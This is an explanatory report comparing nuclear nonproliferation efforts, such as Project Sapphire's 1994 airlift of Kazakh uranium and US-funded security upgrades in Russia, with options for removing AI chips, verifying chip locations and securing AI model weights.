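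Sources still disagree about the total amount of uranium. RFE/RL gives 581 kilograms, while Laumulin (1995), in *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies*, gives 558 kilograms of U-235. Allegar's introduction to Bogue's oral history gives 50 kilograms, which is surely a slip, since Bogue says about 500 in the interview that follows. Some, but not all, of the disagreement arises because some writers count all the uranium and others count only the U-235. At the enrichment Gift measured, 600 kilograms of uranium would contain about 538 kilograms of U-235.

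### Where to send it, and whom to ask

Pentagon official Jeffrey Starr ran the project with a small team from several agencies. They considered leaving the uranium where it was and paying for better guards. According to John Tirpak's *Project Sapphire* (1995), in Air Force Magazine, they soon rejected this because Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep and Washington would never be sure how secure the plant was. Some officials wanted to send the uranium back to Russia, which would have spared the United States legal and financial trouble. The main opponent of bringing it to America was the Department of Energy, whose officials feared that a purchase would create a market for such material. Weber answered that if people were selling bomb material, he wanted them to come to the United States first.

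That danger was small at Ulba because the plant made fuel from uranium enriched at other plants and could not produce more to sell. A known price might still have tempted thieves elsewhere.

The next problem was how to deal with Russia. The State Department wanted to protect its relations with Moscow, while others thought that asking Russia would insult newly independent Kazakhstan and give Russia something to bargain over. An early contact went badly when a junior official at Russia's atomic ministry asked for a cut of the money. Vice President Al Gore then wrote to the Russian prime minister, making clear that he was not asking permission. Nazarbayev telephoned President Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere.

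Russia's indifference is still hard to explain. According to Laumulin, a former Kazakh diplomat, its atomic ministry maintained that Ulba should have held only 167 kilograms of beryllium alloy and 27.5 kilograms of uranium dioxide. He suspects Moscow was saving face. Kassenova thinks the few officials who knew about the uranium may simply have left their posts.

The rest of the delay came from within Washington. The Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country* describes several disputes:

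- **Money.** The Nunn-Lugar law did not specifically allow the Pentagon to buy nuclear material and bring it home, so each payment meant long talks with lawyers.
- **Environmental law.** The government had to publish an assessment before it could store the uranium in Tennessee. Starr's team left out the amount and the chemistry.
- **Local politics.** Tennessee was about to elect a governor and two senators, and any candidate could have made the shipment an issue. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary briefed the candidates in August, and none of them leaked it.

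President Clinton signed the order on 7 October. Laura Holgate, who worked on the project at the Pentagon, said that the government "ought to be ashamed of itself". Courtney was more forgiving, because nobody had done anything like it before. The planners had wanted the uranium out by 1 November, before winter, but the delay made them miss that date by almost three weeks.

### What Kazakhstan got

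The price remains officially secret, at Kazakhstan's request. The Washington Post article puts it at about $27 million, or roughly $45,000 a kilogram, compared with about $34,000 for Russia's warhead uranium. Laumulin gives a range of $15 million to $30 million. Time's *Arms Control* quotes a Pentagon source who put the total at about $100 million, but that includes other assistance.

Kazakh officials were not satisfied with market value because, as one of them told Starr, it only gave the country what it already had. The United States therefore added a $20 million aid package, mostly by enlarging existing programmes. It covered patrol boats for the Caspian Sea, better protection for nuclear material and help finding work for nuclear staff. Serious talks on this package began only after the uranium had reached America, when Kazakhstan had already given up its leverage. Starr took this as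 a sign of trust, but few sellers would do the same.

### Four weeks of packing, nine days of waiting

Three C-5s, the US Air Force's largest transport planes, brought the team to Ust-Kamenogorsk on 9 and 10 October. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* lists 31 members: 25 technicians from the contractor that ran Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, a communications technician, a doctor, and four staff of the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency. They had practised all summer in a mock-up of the warehouse.

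The uranium came in seven types of material, including metal chunks, powder and fuel rods, and much of it contained beryllium. Beryllium is toxic and reflects neutrons, which makes an accidental chain reaction more likely. The proportion of beryllium varied between containers, so the technicians had to analyse the material as they went. They handled it in sealed boxes with built-in gloves and baked some of it dry, because water also makes a chain reaction more likely. Between 14 October and 11 November, working 12 hours a day and six days a week, they emptied 1,032 containers weighing about 2,200 kilograms in all and repacked the contents into 448 drums.

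The after-action report praises the technicians' skill but harshly criticizes almost everything else. Team members discussed classified details within earshot of foreigners at the hotel, and some called home on the local telephone system. One Ulba employee led two Americans into a building where a container of beryllium and uranium was on fire.

The lapses in secrecy mattered more as the work went on, because once the uranium was packed in drums, anyone could handle it safely, including thieves. The plan called for five C-5s, but only three reached the staging base in Turkey, and the duty officers did not know that anyone had asked for five. Bad weather, old forecasts and mechanical faults caused further delays. The packed uranium, enough for at least 20 bombs, waited nine days for a plane.

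At 3 a.m. on 20 November the first trucks set out on the 18-mile drive to the airport, sliding on black ice, with Weber in the lead car. Airport workers cleared the runway with a jet engine mounted on a truck. One C-5 left that day with half the uranium, and the rest followed on 21 November. The planes flew about 20 hours to Delaware, refuelling in the air, and unmarked trucks took the drums to Oak Ridge.

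The two governments told the public only after that, on 23 November. The uranium went into storage under safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, and the Americans later diluted it for power stations. Kazakh officials afterwards told the Americans about other dangers, including spent fuel that contained tons of plutonium. In 2026, Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba. But the Washington Post article points out that the same approach could not work in Russia, which had far more material and was much more suspicious.

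### The crates addressed to Tehran

Many accounts of Sapphire mention Iran, but they differ on the details. Potter wrote that the team found empty canisters with Tehran addresses during the repacking. The Manassas Journal Messenger reported that Gift and Weber found crates labelled for Iran on their earlier visit. It adds that Ulba workers denied the crates held weapons-grade uranium, that nobody ever confirmed the contents, and that the shipper disappeared when questions arose. RFE/RL describes crates of beryllium that the plant had addressed to Tehran but never sent.

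The declassified record does not settle whether there were crates addressed to Tehran at the Ulba plant. The after-action report does not mention any, though its writer included details as embarrassing as a drunken colleague's ruined hotel room. Gift's report covers only the samples. Several accounts mention crates or canisters, so something with a Tehran address was probably there. Beryllium is a plausible cargo, because Ulba produced it and it has uses in both industry and warheads. None of these sources offers evidence that highly enriched uranium went to Iran, and the final count was higher than the declared stock. But the paper records were so poor that this surplus does not prove that none had left earlier.

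### Venezuela: a smaller job for an experienced team

In May 2026 the United States announced that it had removed the last enriched uranium from Venezuela. The uranium was in the RV-1 research reactor near Caracas, which had shut down in 1991. The US energy secretary visited the country in February, and specialists assessed the site in March. They removed the uranium from the reactor less than six weeks after that first site visit, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which runs such removals for the US government. The Venezuelan military guarded the cask of uranium on its 100-mile journey to Puerto Cabello, and a British ship then carried it to the United States.

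The U-235 figures below are calculated from the amounts and enrichments.

| | Kazakhstan, 1994 | Venezuela, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | About 600 kg | 13.5 kg |
| Enrichment | About 90% | Just above 20% |
| U-235 contained | About 540 kg | About 2.7 kg |
| Form | Seven types of material in 1,032 containers | 20 fuel assemblies, two plates and six small pieces |
| Time from first sampling or site visit | More than eight months to departure | Less than six weeks to removal from the reactor |
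| Destination | Oak Ridge, after a dispute | Savannah River Site, which already took such fuel |

The Venezuelan removal was fast largely because the quantity was small. The fuel was also in solid pieces that fit in a standard cask, so nobody had to analyse a thousand buckets. According to Savannah River Site's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission*, the receiving site in South Carolina had to restart maintenance and retrain operators. It did not have to invent a procedure, though. NNSA and its predecessors also had experience that Sapphire's planners lacked, having removed or accounted for more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries since 1996.

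Politics also helped. American forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro in January, and the authorities who replaced him had strong reasons to cooperate with Washington. They did so willingly, though under pressure.

The uranium posed only a modest danger, although Savannah River's announcement calls it a significant proliferation risk. It was barely enriched enough to count as HEU. It was also inside spent fuel, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) points out, so a bomb-maker would have had to extract it chemically and then enrich it much further. Even with no losses, its 2.7 kilograms of U-235 would yield only about 3 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, while the IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 25 kilograms of U-235. The fuel had sat in a closed reactor for 35 years, so the six weeks are better evidence of how fast a prepared team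 can work than of how fast governments deal with leftover uranium.

### When the holder keeps it

A holder can change its mind even after the material is packed for shipment. In November 2009, Libya was due to send Russia seven casks of spent reactor fuel containing 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It stopped the shipment at the last moment and let the casks go only on 21 December, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2009 HEU shipment from Libya detailed* (2010). Libya held back the shipment, the last thing it had to bargain with, because it was unhappy with the deal. In American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published, Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained that Libya had received too little in return for giving up its weapons programmes.

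Belarus agreed in December 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, then suspended the work in August 2011 after the United States imposed new sanctions over its treatment of the political opposition. The American officials seeking the uranium could not separate their request from the rest of US policy.

South Africa has held out for much longer. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and kept the uranium. The Center for Public Integrity reported that foreign experts estimate there are about 220 kilograms (485 pounds) of it in a vault at the Pelindaba research centre. The United States has pressed for its removal, especially since armed intruders broke into Pelindaba in 2007. South Africa says that it guards the uranium properly and has the right to keep it for peaceful uses such as making medical isotopes. It also resents such demands from countries that keep their own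 bombs.

More money would probably not persuade South Africa to sell its uranium. Kazakhstan's leaders saw their uranium as a burden that they could not afford to guard. South Africa sees its stock as a national asset, holds it under international inspection and, as a functioning state, can refuse to sell indefinitely.

### AI chips: easy to carry, easy to replace

AI chips would be much easier to remove than uranium because they can be packed without a glovebox. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 10,000 of these chips would weigh about 160 tons, which two C-5 cargo planes could carry.

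The difficulty with removing chips is that their owner can replace them, since chip makers sell millions of AI chips a year. Chips also lose their value within a few years as better ones appear, while HEU stays dangerous indefinitely. A year of argument like Sapphire's would therefore use up a good part of a chip's working life.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the illegal export of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips. Prosecutors said workers in a related scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

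The whole Texas operation involved $160 million, enough to buy about 5,300 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The operation would account for about 4% of that middle figure, and the seizure for even less. On the day of the announcement, President Trump also changed the policy, saying that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

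#### Location checks and remote disabling

Since seizures catch so little, some legislators want chips to report where they are. The usual method times a chip's reply to a server and uses the speed of light to calculate how far away the chip could be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. Each chip must sign its replies with a secret key, since otherwise another machine in Singapore could reply in its place.

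The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks on advanced chips sold abroad and oblige exporters to report diverted chips. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it. Smugglers will not install it, but a voluntary check can still help an honest data-centre operator prove that its chips have not moved, and a failure to respond gives inspectors a reason to visit.

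Chips can also be disabled remotely. In one design, the maker sends a command that stops the chip. In another, the chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, so a smuggler cannot keep it running by keeping it offline. The second design is harder to evade, but it would also stop honest customers' chips whenever the licensing system failed.

Nvidia has rejected both kill switches and location checks, arguing in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. It also has customers to lose in China, where regulators had summoned it in July over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had such risks. The security objection to kill switches is serious, because an attacker with one stolen signing key could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. The objection is much weaker against location checks, which cannot stop a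 chip from working. Neither measure would do much about chips already in use unless their owners agreed to install new software.

#### What leaves with the chips

Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 chips and rents another 500 abroad. If a government removes all the chips it owns, the laboratory loses two-thirds of its computing power. But if it then rents 600 more, it has 1,100 chips, only 27% fewer than it started with. If it rents 1,000 more, it loses only money. Chip removal therefore depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are and refusing those who have just lost their hardware.

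A laboratory that loses its chips still has its model weights. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips for months, so the loss could badly delay the laboratory's next model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and a single server is often enough for one copy. The laboratory could therefore lose 99% of its chips and still be able to use a dangerous model it already has.

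## Securing dangerous assets where they are

Project Sapphire removed the nuclear material from one warehouse. Russia had about a thousand times as much, roughly 603 metric tons of weapons-usable HEU and plutonium, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). One or two people could carry it in the forms in which it was kept. The uranium purchase was far larger than any airlift, but it took 20 years to work through 500 tons, and Russia had no intention of giving up the rest. Some of the material also had lawful uses, such as fuelling submarines and research reactors. The United States therefore paid to protect it where it was. Guarding is a weaker remedy than removal because the danger remains and someone has to keep paying for the protection.

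### Bricked-up windows and computerised accounts

The US Department of Energy began this work with Russia in 1993 and two years later set up a separate programme for it, called Material Protection, Control and Accounting. Protection means fences, steel doors and cameras. Control means badges that keep unauthorised staff out and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Accounting means measuring the material and recording it in a database, so that staff can tell when some is missing.

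GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes two stages of security upgrades. "Rapid" upgrades took 6 to 12 months. Workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and sealed containers, and sites barred anyone from handling nuclear material alone. "Comprehensive" upgrades took another 18 to 24 months and added motion detectors, alarm stations and computerised accounts.

The first stage mainly delays burglars. It does much less to stop theft by employees, whom the American side considered the greatest threat, because people who work with uranium every day already have access to it. To catch an employee who takes home a few grams a week, a site needs accurate records of how much uranium it has, and those mostly came in the second stage.

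Some of the best measures were crude. At Mayak, a big plutonium producer, the programme laid one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches holding more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. The blocks rarely fail and don't need anyone to operate them. Other measures depended on staff using them, and GAO's auditors saw problems at three of the nine sites they visited for the 2001 report. One site left the gate to its central store open all day so that staff would not have to work the combination locks. At another, the auditors set off the metal detectors and the guards did nothing. The third kept material in old containers while some of its heavy new ones were empty.

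The US Department of Energy was not allowed to pay the guards' salaries or give them weapons, so it supplied helmets, radios and winter uniforms, and helped sites move guard posts closer to the material.

Storing the material in fewer buildings would have made the work easier, but consolidation went slowly. In 1999 the department expected to help Russia clear 50 buildings and five entire sites by 2010. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) found that Russia had cleared 25 buildings and one site. Rosatom had not shown the Americans any plan to reduce its number of sites.

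The table below shows how much the programme covered over time. The first row comes from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* of March 2000, and the 2003 row comes from an audit described in Fox News' *Russia's Nukes May Be Vulnerable*. The other rows come from the audits mentioned above. Most of the percentages are calculated from the auditors' figures.

| Date | Area | Buildings with upgrades | Material covered |
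|---|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | Russia and other former Soviet states | 113 of 332 (34%), all complete | About 7% of 650 tons |
| February 2001 | Russia | 115 of 252 (46%), of which 81 complete | 32% of 603 tons; 14% with complete systems |
| 2003 | Russia | No comparable count | 38% of 600 tons |
| September 2006 | Russia and nine other countries | 175 of 210 (83%), of which 124 complete | About 300 tons, or half of the 600 in the former Soviet Union |
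| 2010 | Russia | 195 of 214 (91%) | No figure given |

In the 2006 row, the programme looked 83% finished by buildings but only half finished by weight. In February of that year, the department had switched from counting tons to counting buildings. Its list included only buildings where it planned to work, so it left out two plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads, and where the department believed there were hundreds of tons of material. The department also called a building "secured" once it had the rapid upgrades, even if it still lacked the comprehensive ones.

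### The BN-350 fuel: guarded for years, then moved inland

Guarding a dangerous asset can also keep it safe until it can be moved. The BN-350 was a Soviet reactor at Aktau, a busy Kazakh port on the Caspian Sea. It made plutonium for weapons and also supplied the city with electricity, heat and 9 million gallons of water a day. American specialists began working to protect its fuel in 1996, three years before Kazakhstan shut the reactor down.

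According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia security experts help Kazakhstan safely transport, store Soviet-era bomb materials*, the spent fuel contained 10 metric tons of HEU and 3 tons of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for 775 weapons. That total appears to assume 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, which gives 400 uranium weapons and 375 plutonium weapons. The uranium count is probably too high, because the 25-kilogram figure assumes weapons-grade uranium and fuel for this type of reactor is normally much less enriched. The plutonium alone would still have made the spent fuel a far bigger danger than the uranium at Ulba.

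The fuel filled 60 concrete and steel casks weighing 100 tons each, or 6,000 tons in all, which ruled out an airlift like Sapphire's. Kazakhstan instead moved the casks to a remote site in the north-east, where thieves would find them harder to reach. Three Americans rode along on a rehearsal in December 2009. Crews checked the tracks for explosives, and the guards had two railcars in case attackers hit one. Twelve trips followed in 2010, each taking four days by train and then a further stretch by truck. The last cask arrived on 18 November.

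The effort took 14 years, compared with about one for Sapphire. Kazakhstan kept its material, so it still has to guard the casks, but they are now at one isolated site instead of in a port.

### Agreements, access and money

Before any of this work could start, the two governments needed a framework, usually called an umbrella agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* explains that these agreements set out the legal immunities of American staff and the customs rules for their equipment. Separate agreements then covered each project. Russia signed its umbrella agreement in 1992 and extended it in 1999 and 2006. American officials told GAO in 2010 that almost all their work at Russian nuclear sites would be impossible without it.

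Liability is the most sensitive part of such agreements. A contractor that caused an accident in a plutonium store could face claims far larger than its fee, so it wants the host country to carry that risk. The host sees this as a foreigner asking to be excused in advance for any harm it causes. The 1992 agreement left nearly all the risk with Russia.

Access was the biggest practical obstacle. The American teams wanted to enter buildings to see what kind of material was there, design suitable protection and check that the equipment worked. Russia's secrecy laws restricted entry, and in 2001 the teams could not enter 104 of the 252 buildings on their list, including 73% of those at the weapons laboratories. The lack of access also wasted money, as at Tomsk-7, where a team installed equipment without verifying what it was protecting and reviewers later decided that the material posed little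 danger.

The department tried to get around this by accepting photographs, videotapes, a visit by a single team member or a director's signed statement, and it paid only after receiving the promised evidence. In November 2004 it also showed senior Russian officials around Pantex, the American plant that assembles warheads, in the hope of a return invitation. None came, and Rosatom even turned down help that required no access. Senator Lugar thought it would be absurd to give up because of such refusals, and asked in 2003 what alternative there was.

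Guarding also needs continuing funding. In 1995 the department expected to finish installing the equipment by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 it estimated that the whole programme would cost $2.2 billion through 2020, including $712 million to help Russia operate and support the systems. Congress wanted Russia to take over by January 2013, then moved the deadline to 2018.

### Did the aid pay for Russian weapons?

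Critics said that US payments for security freed Russian money for worse purposes. The Cato Institute argued that the aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so helped pay for new weapons and the war in Chechnya. Republicans made a similar argument during George W. Bush's first term, according to the retired Russian general Dvorkin (2015), and Congress reduced funding in 2002. The Pentagon's share fell from $443 million to $403 million, then recovered to $451 million by 2004.

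Whether the criticism is right depends on what Russia would have done without the aid. Suppose the United States spends $100 million on fences and alarms. If Russia would otherwise have paid for 10% of that work, the aid frees $10 million for other things. If it would have paid for 90%, the aid frees $90 million and adds little security.

In the 1990s the true share was probably low, since Russia was not even paying its nuclear workers on time. As late as 2001, officials at six of the nine sites GAO visited said they would struggle to operate the new systems without help. By September 2006 Rosatom's deputy head was saying Russia no longer needed American money, which strengthened the criticism. Even then, three of the four research institutes GAO visited for its 2007 audit were worried about paying for maintenance.

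Supporters also argued that the aid was cheap. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, called it "defense by other means", because helping to take weapons out of service cost far less than maintaining forces to deter them. When some members of Congress wanted to make the aid depend on Russia's wider behaviour, opponents replied that Russia might refuse the money and keep its weapons and its policies.

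### Did the upgrades last?

The other criticism was that Russia would let the equipment decay. This is hard to reconcile with the first criticism, because a government that would have paid for security anyway would probably also have maintained the equipment.

The one clear case of decay was at a Russian facility where the Americans finished work in 1998 but had no access from 1999 until 2002. When they returned, the systems were in severe disrepair, and fixing them cost about $800,000. The department had no specific plan for maintaining the site. It later wrote guidelines on matters such as training, spare parts and regular testing, and its teams began grading each site on them. Between GAO's 2010 audit and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high grades at 25 sites rose by about half and the number of low grades fell by about half.

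Those grades measured whether a site was ready to manage alone, and nobody outside Russia has been able to check what happened next. The experts interviewed for GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) thought Russia had probably kept up its defences against outsiders but was neglecting the threat from employees. They disagreed about whether it was spending enough. Some early cameras were already obsolete when the Americans left. Harvard's Belfer Center still judged Russian nuclear security "dramatically better" than in the 1990s. That seems right, but the improvement since 2014 could be smaller than the grades suggest, especially where security depended on electronics that wear out.

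### How Russia ended the cooperation

The break took several years. In 2010 a Russian Foreign Ministry official told GAO that the umbrella agreement should not continue beyond 2013. In October 2012 the ministry said publicly that it wanted a different, more modern legal framework, and Russian officials complained that the programme made their country look like an aid recipient (von Twickel, 2012).

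When the agreement expired in June 2013, the two governments replaced it with a narrower arrangement. Work with Rosatom continued, but work with the Russian Ministry of Defence stopped (Arms Control Association, *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends*, 2015), so cooperation at the warhead storage sites ended first.

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, and the United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy and science as part of its sanctions. According to the Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation*, Rosatom later blamed this cutoff for the break in nuclear security cooperation. That December, Congress voted to withhold the $92.3 million that the Department of Energy had requested for the coming year's work in Russia. The same month, Russian officials told the Americans in Moscow that the work with Rosatom was over. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert,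 told PRI (2015) that it was no longer politically acceptable for Russia's leaders to look like a weak country that needed American help.

Joint US-Russian work on security upgrades stopped at eight Rosatom sites. One site still lacked several kilometres of new fence with towers and sensors. At another, the United States had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer and $300,000 for alarm software, but Russia never signed the contracts. The US government said Russia would pay for the remaining work itself.

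Some cooperation survived for a while, such as returning Russian-origin highly enriched uranium from other countries. Rosatom said it would resume the rest on the basis of equality. But in October 2016 Russia also suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016). American law has largely banned new spending in Russia since the 2015 budget. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but no secretary had done so by 2020.

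This history suggests that outsiders who may have to leave at short notice should start with the crude measures, because those keep working without them.

### Five levels of security for model weights

AI model weights are well suited to being guarded where they are, because their developer has a lawful use for them and removing the original would leave any copies in place. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Sella Nevo and others, defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. These levels are the usual way to describe how well a developer guards its weights.

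| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker can spend |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

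The levels are still in use, but the budgets are out of date. AI agents can now do much of the work of a human hacker, so the same attack probably costs less than in 2024. The report also linked some levels to existing US government standards. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and SL4 includes the rules for high-impact systems.

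The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) covers the top security level. It cites government documents on rooms for handling secret intelligence, protected cables and enclosures that block radio signals. Meeting SL5 therefore depends partly on having suitable buildings, much as protecting plutonium does.

Developers appear to be well short of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varies across the industry and may not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Better protection for hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still described protecting weights from the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. Barnett,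 Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated weight security "medium" for readiness, meaning it needs significant effort before real-world use.

Most of this evidence concerns promises, and the open gate in Russia shows that promises don't guarantee security. Some of the promises are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 0% for measurable security targets. That developer planned to adopt measures based on RAND's report "if and when" its models proved good at specified dangerous tasks. Waiting is risky because the measures could take years to put in place, and a thief might need only a day to steal a model. AI developers have no public equivalent of the GAO audits, in which outsiders visited the sites and counted the buildings.

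#### Fewer copies

Reducing the number of storage sites matters even more for weights than for uranium, because a thief who robs one data centre gets the whole model, while one who robs a uranium store gets only what is there, and usually only what he can carry. Suppose a company keeps a model in 50 data centres, and each has a 2% chance of a successful theft each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five data centres, it is about 10%.

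*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in a small number of places, perhaps the data centre where the developer trained the model and a few others, mainly so that inspectors can monitor every use of the model. This would require another party to confirm that even insiders could not steal the weights. Commercial developers have a strong reason to resist, because they may have to rent computing power wherever they can find it to serve all their customers. Even if the weights were perfectly secure, a competitor could still distil the model by training on its answers.

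### Should a government help a rival guard its model?

Suppose a government learns that a laboratory in a rival country has a dangerous model and guards it badly. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on, so the government has a selfish reason to help secure it. But a laboratory that no longer fears theft may train more ambitious models. It may also win new customers. *AI Security Priorities* mentions that stronger hardware protection could let developers supply models for highly sensitive national security work, which the government would hardly want a rival's laboratory to do. The government's advisers might also reveal how laboratories in their own country protect themselves. And if the help worked, the government's spies would find it harder to learn what the rival had built.

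When the United States faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that both sides saw the benefit, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets.

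Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear assistance found that more complicated technology is harder to share. Ding compared American cooperation with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and with China, including failed attempts. Hatz notes that for complex systems, the two sides also need close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

The GAO audits fit this pattern. In Russia, after years of joint work, Americans helped design alarm systems inside many nuclear buildings, though not the most secret ones. In China, according to the 2010 audit, political sensitivities limited them to training, demonstrations and exchanges of good practice. Protecting model weights against a determined state is much more like designing a complete alarm system than fitting a simple lock.

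Bucknall and colleagues look at four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may advance dangerous AI in general.
- It may help the rival to catch up or pull ahead.
- It may expose secrets.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden way into a shared system.

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on common standards and methods for checking claims about AI systems than on shared infrastructure or tests of what models can do. To protect model weights, they suggest that rivals develop general standards together while each laboratory keeps its own defences confidential. Researchers could also work on ways for outsiders to confirm that weights are adequately protected without seeing them, much as nuclear inspectors check safeguards. Countries already cooperate on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret.

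This is sensible, but the safest kind of help may also be the least useful. A competent rival can already read published standards, and a careless laboratory is more likely to lack will or money than instructions. In Russia, much of the benefit came from paying for equipment and going inside the buildings to check it, which is the kind of help that reveals the most.

A government can deal more easily with a careless developer in its own country. It can send inspectors and order the developer to improve, without worrying about strengthening a foreign rival. If it also offers money or experts, it can ask for something in return, as Congress did when it attached conditions to the Nunn-Lugar aid. The developer might have to accept outside testing of its models, for example, or keep its weights in fewer places. If the developer later breaks the agreement, the government can stop paying and withdraw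 its experts, but the developer keeps whatever they taught its staff.

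## Why know-how is harder to control than material

Planes carried uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994, but advisers cannot take back what they have taught. The table compares material, files and skill on the factors that determine whether an outsider can remove a capability.

| Question | Material (uranium, chips) | Files (bomb designs, model weights) | Skill (bomb designers, model trainers) |
|---|---|---|---|
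| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, by weight or serial number | Only the copies the holder admits to | The people, yes; what they can do, only roughly |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Often, because plants and data centres are large | Hardly; even a very big model fits on a pocket-sized drive | Only when people publish, travel or build something |
| Does use consume it? | Reactors use up uranium, and chips wear out | No | No; practice improves it and disuse erodes it |
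| Can the holder duplicate it? | No, only make or buy more | Yes, in minutes or hours | Yes, by years of teaching |
| Does the holder lose it by passing it on? | Yes | No | No, unless the skilled person leaves |

Files and skill are both hard for inspectors to find, but files spread much faster. Suppose every expert trains two others every five years. Ten experts would become 30 after five years and 90 after ten. Ten people with a file can share it with 80 others in an afternoon, reaching the same total.

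### What documents leave out

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-20th century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would let a beginner ride one. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes a similar problem among physics laboratories that tried to build cyclotrons, the first powerful atom-smashers, in the 1930s. The inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers on cyclotrons, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired someone from Berkeley.

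In the best-known study of the problem, published in 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which Canadian defence scientists had already got working. He found none that had succeeded from published papers alone. Every successful builder had been in personal contact with someone who had a working laser, and talking to go-betweens who had never built one did not help. Some scientists withheld details from competitors, but often they did not know which details mattered.

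The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that making a bomb also depends on skill that people carry with them, and that a country could therefore lose that skill. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943 the basic idea of an atomic bomb was clear enough for one physicist to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. Many physicists thought the only remaining obstacle was the supply of plutonium and uranium. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi report that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because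 its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the laboratories had put as much of their knowledge as they could into huge computer programs. Designers still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the size of the real explosion was within 25% of it, and they used their judgement to decide when to trust the program. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of bomb design and given up.

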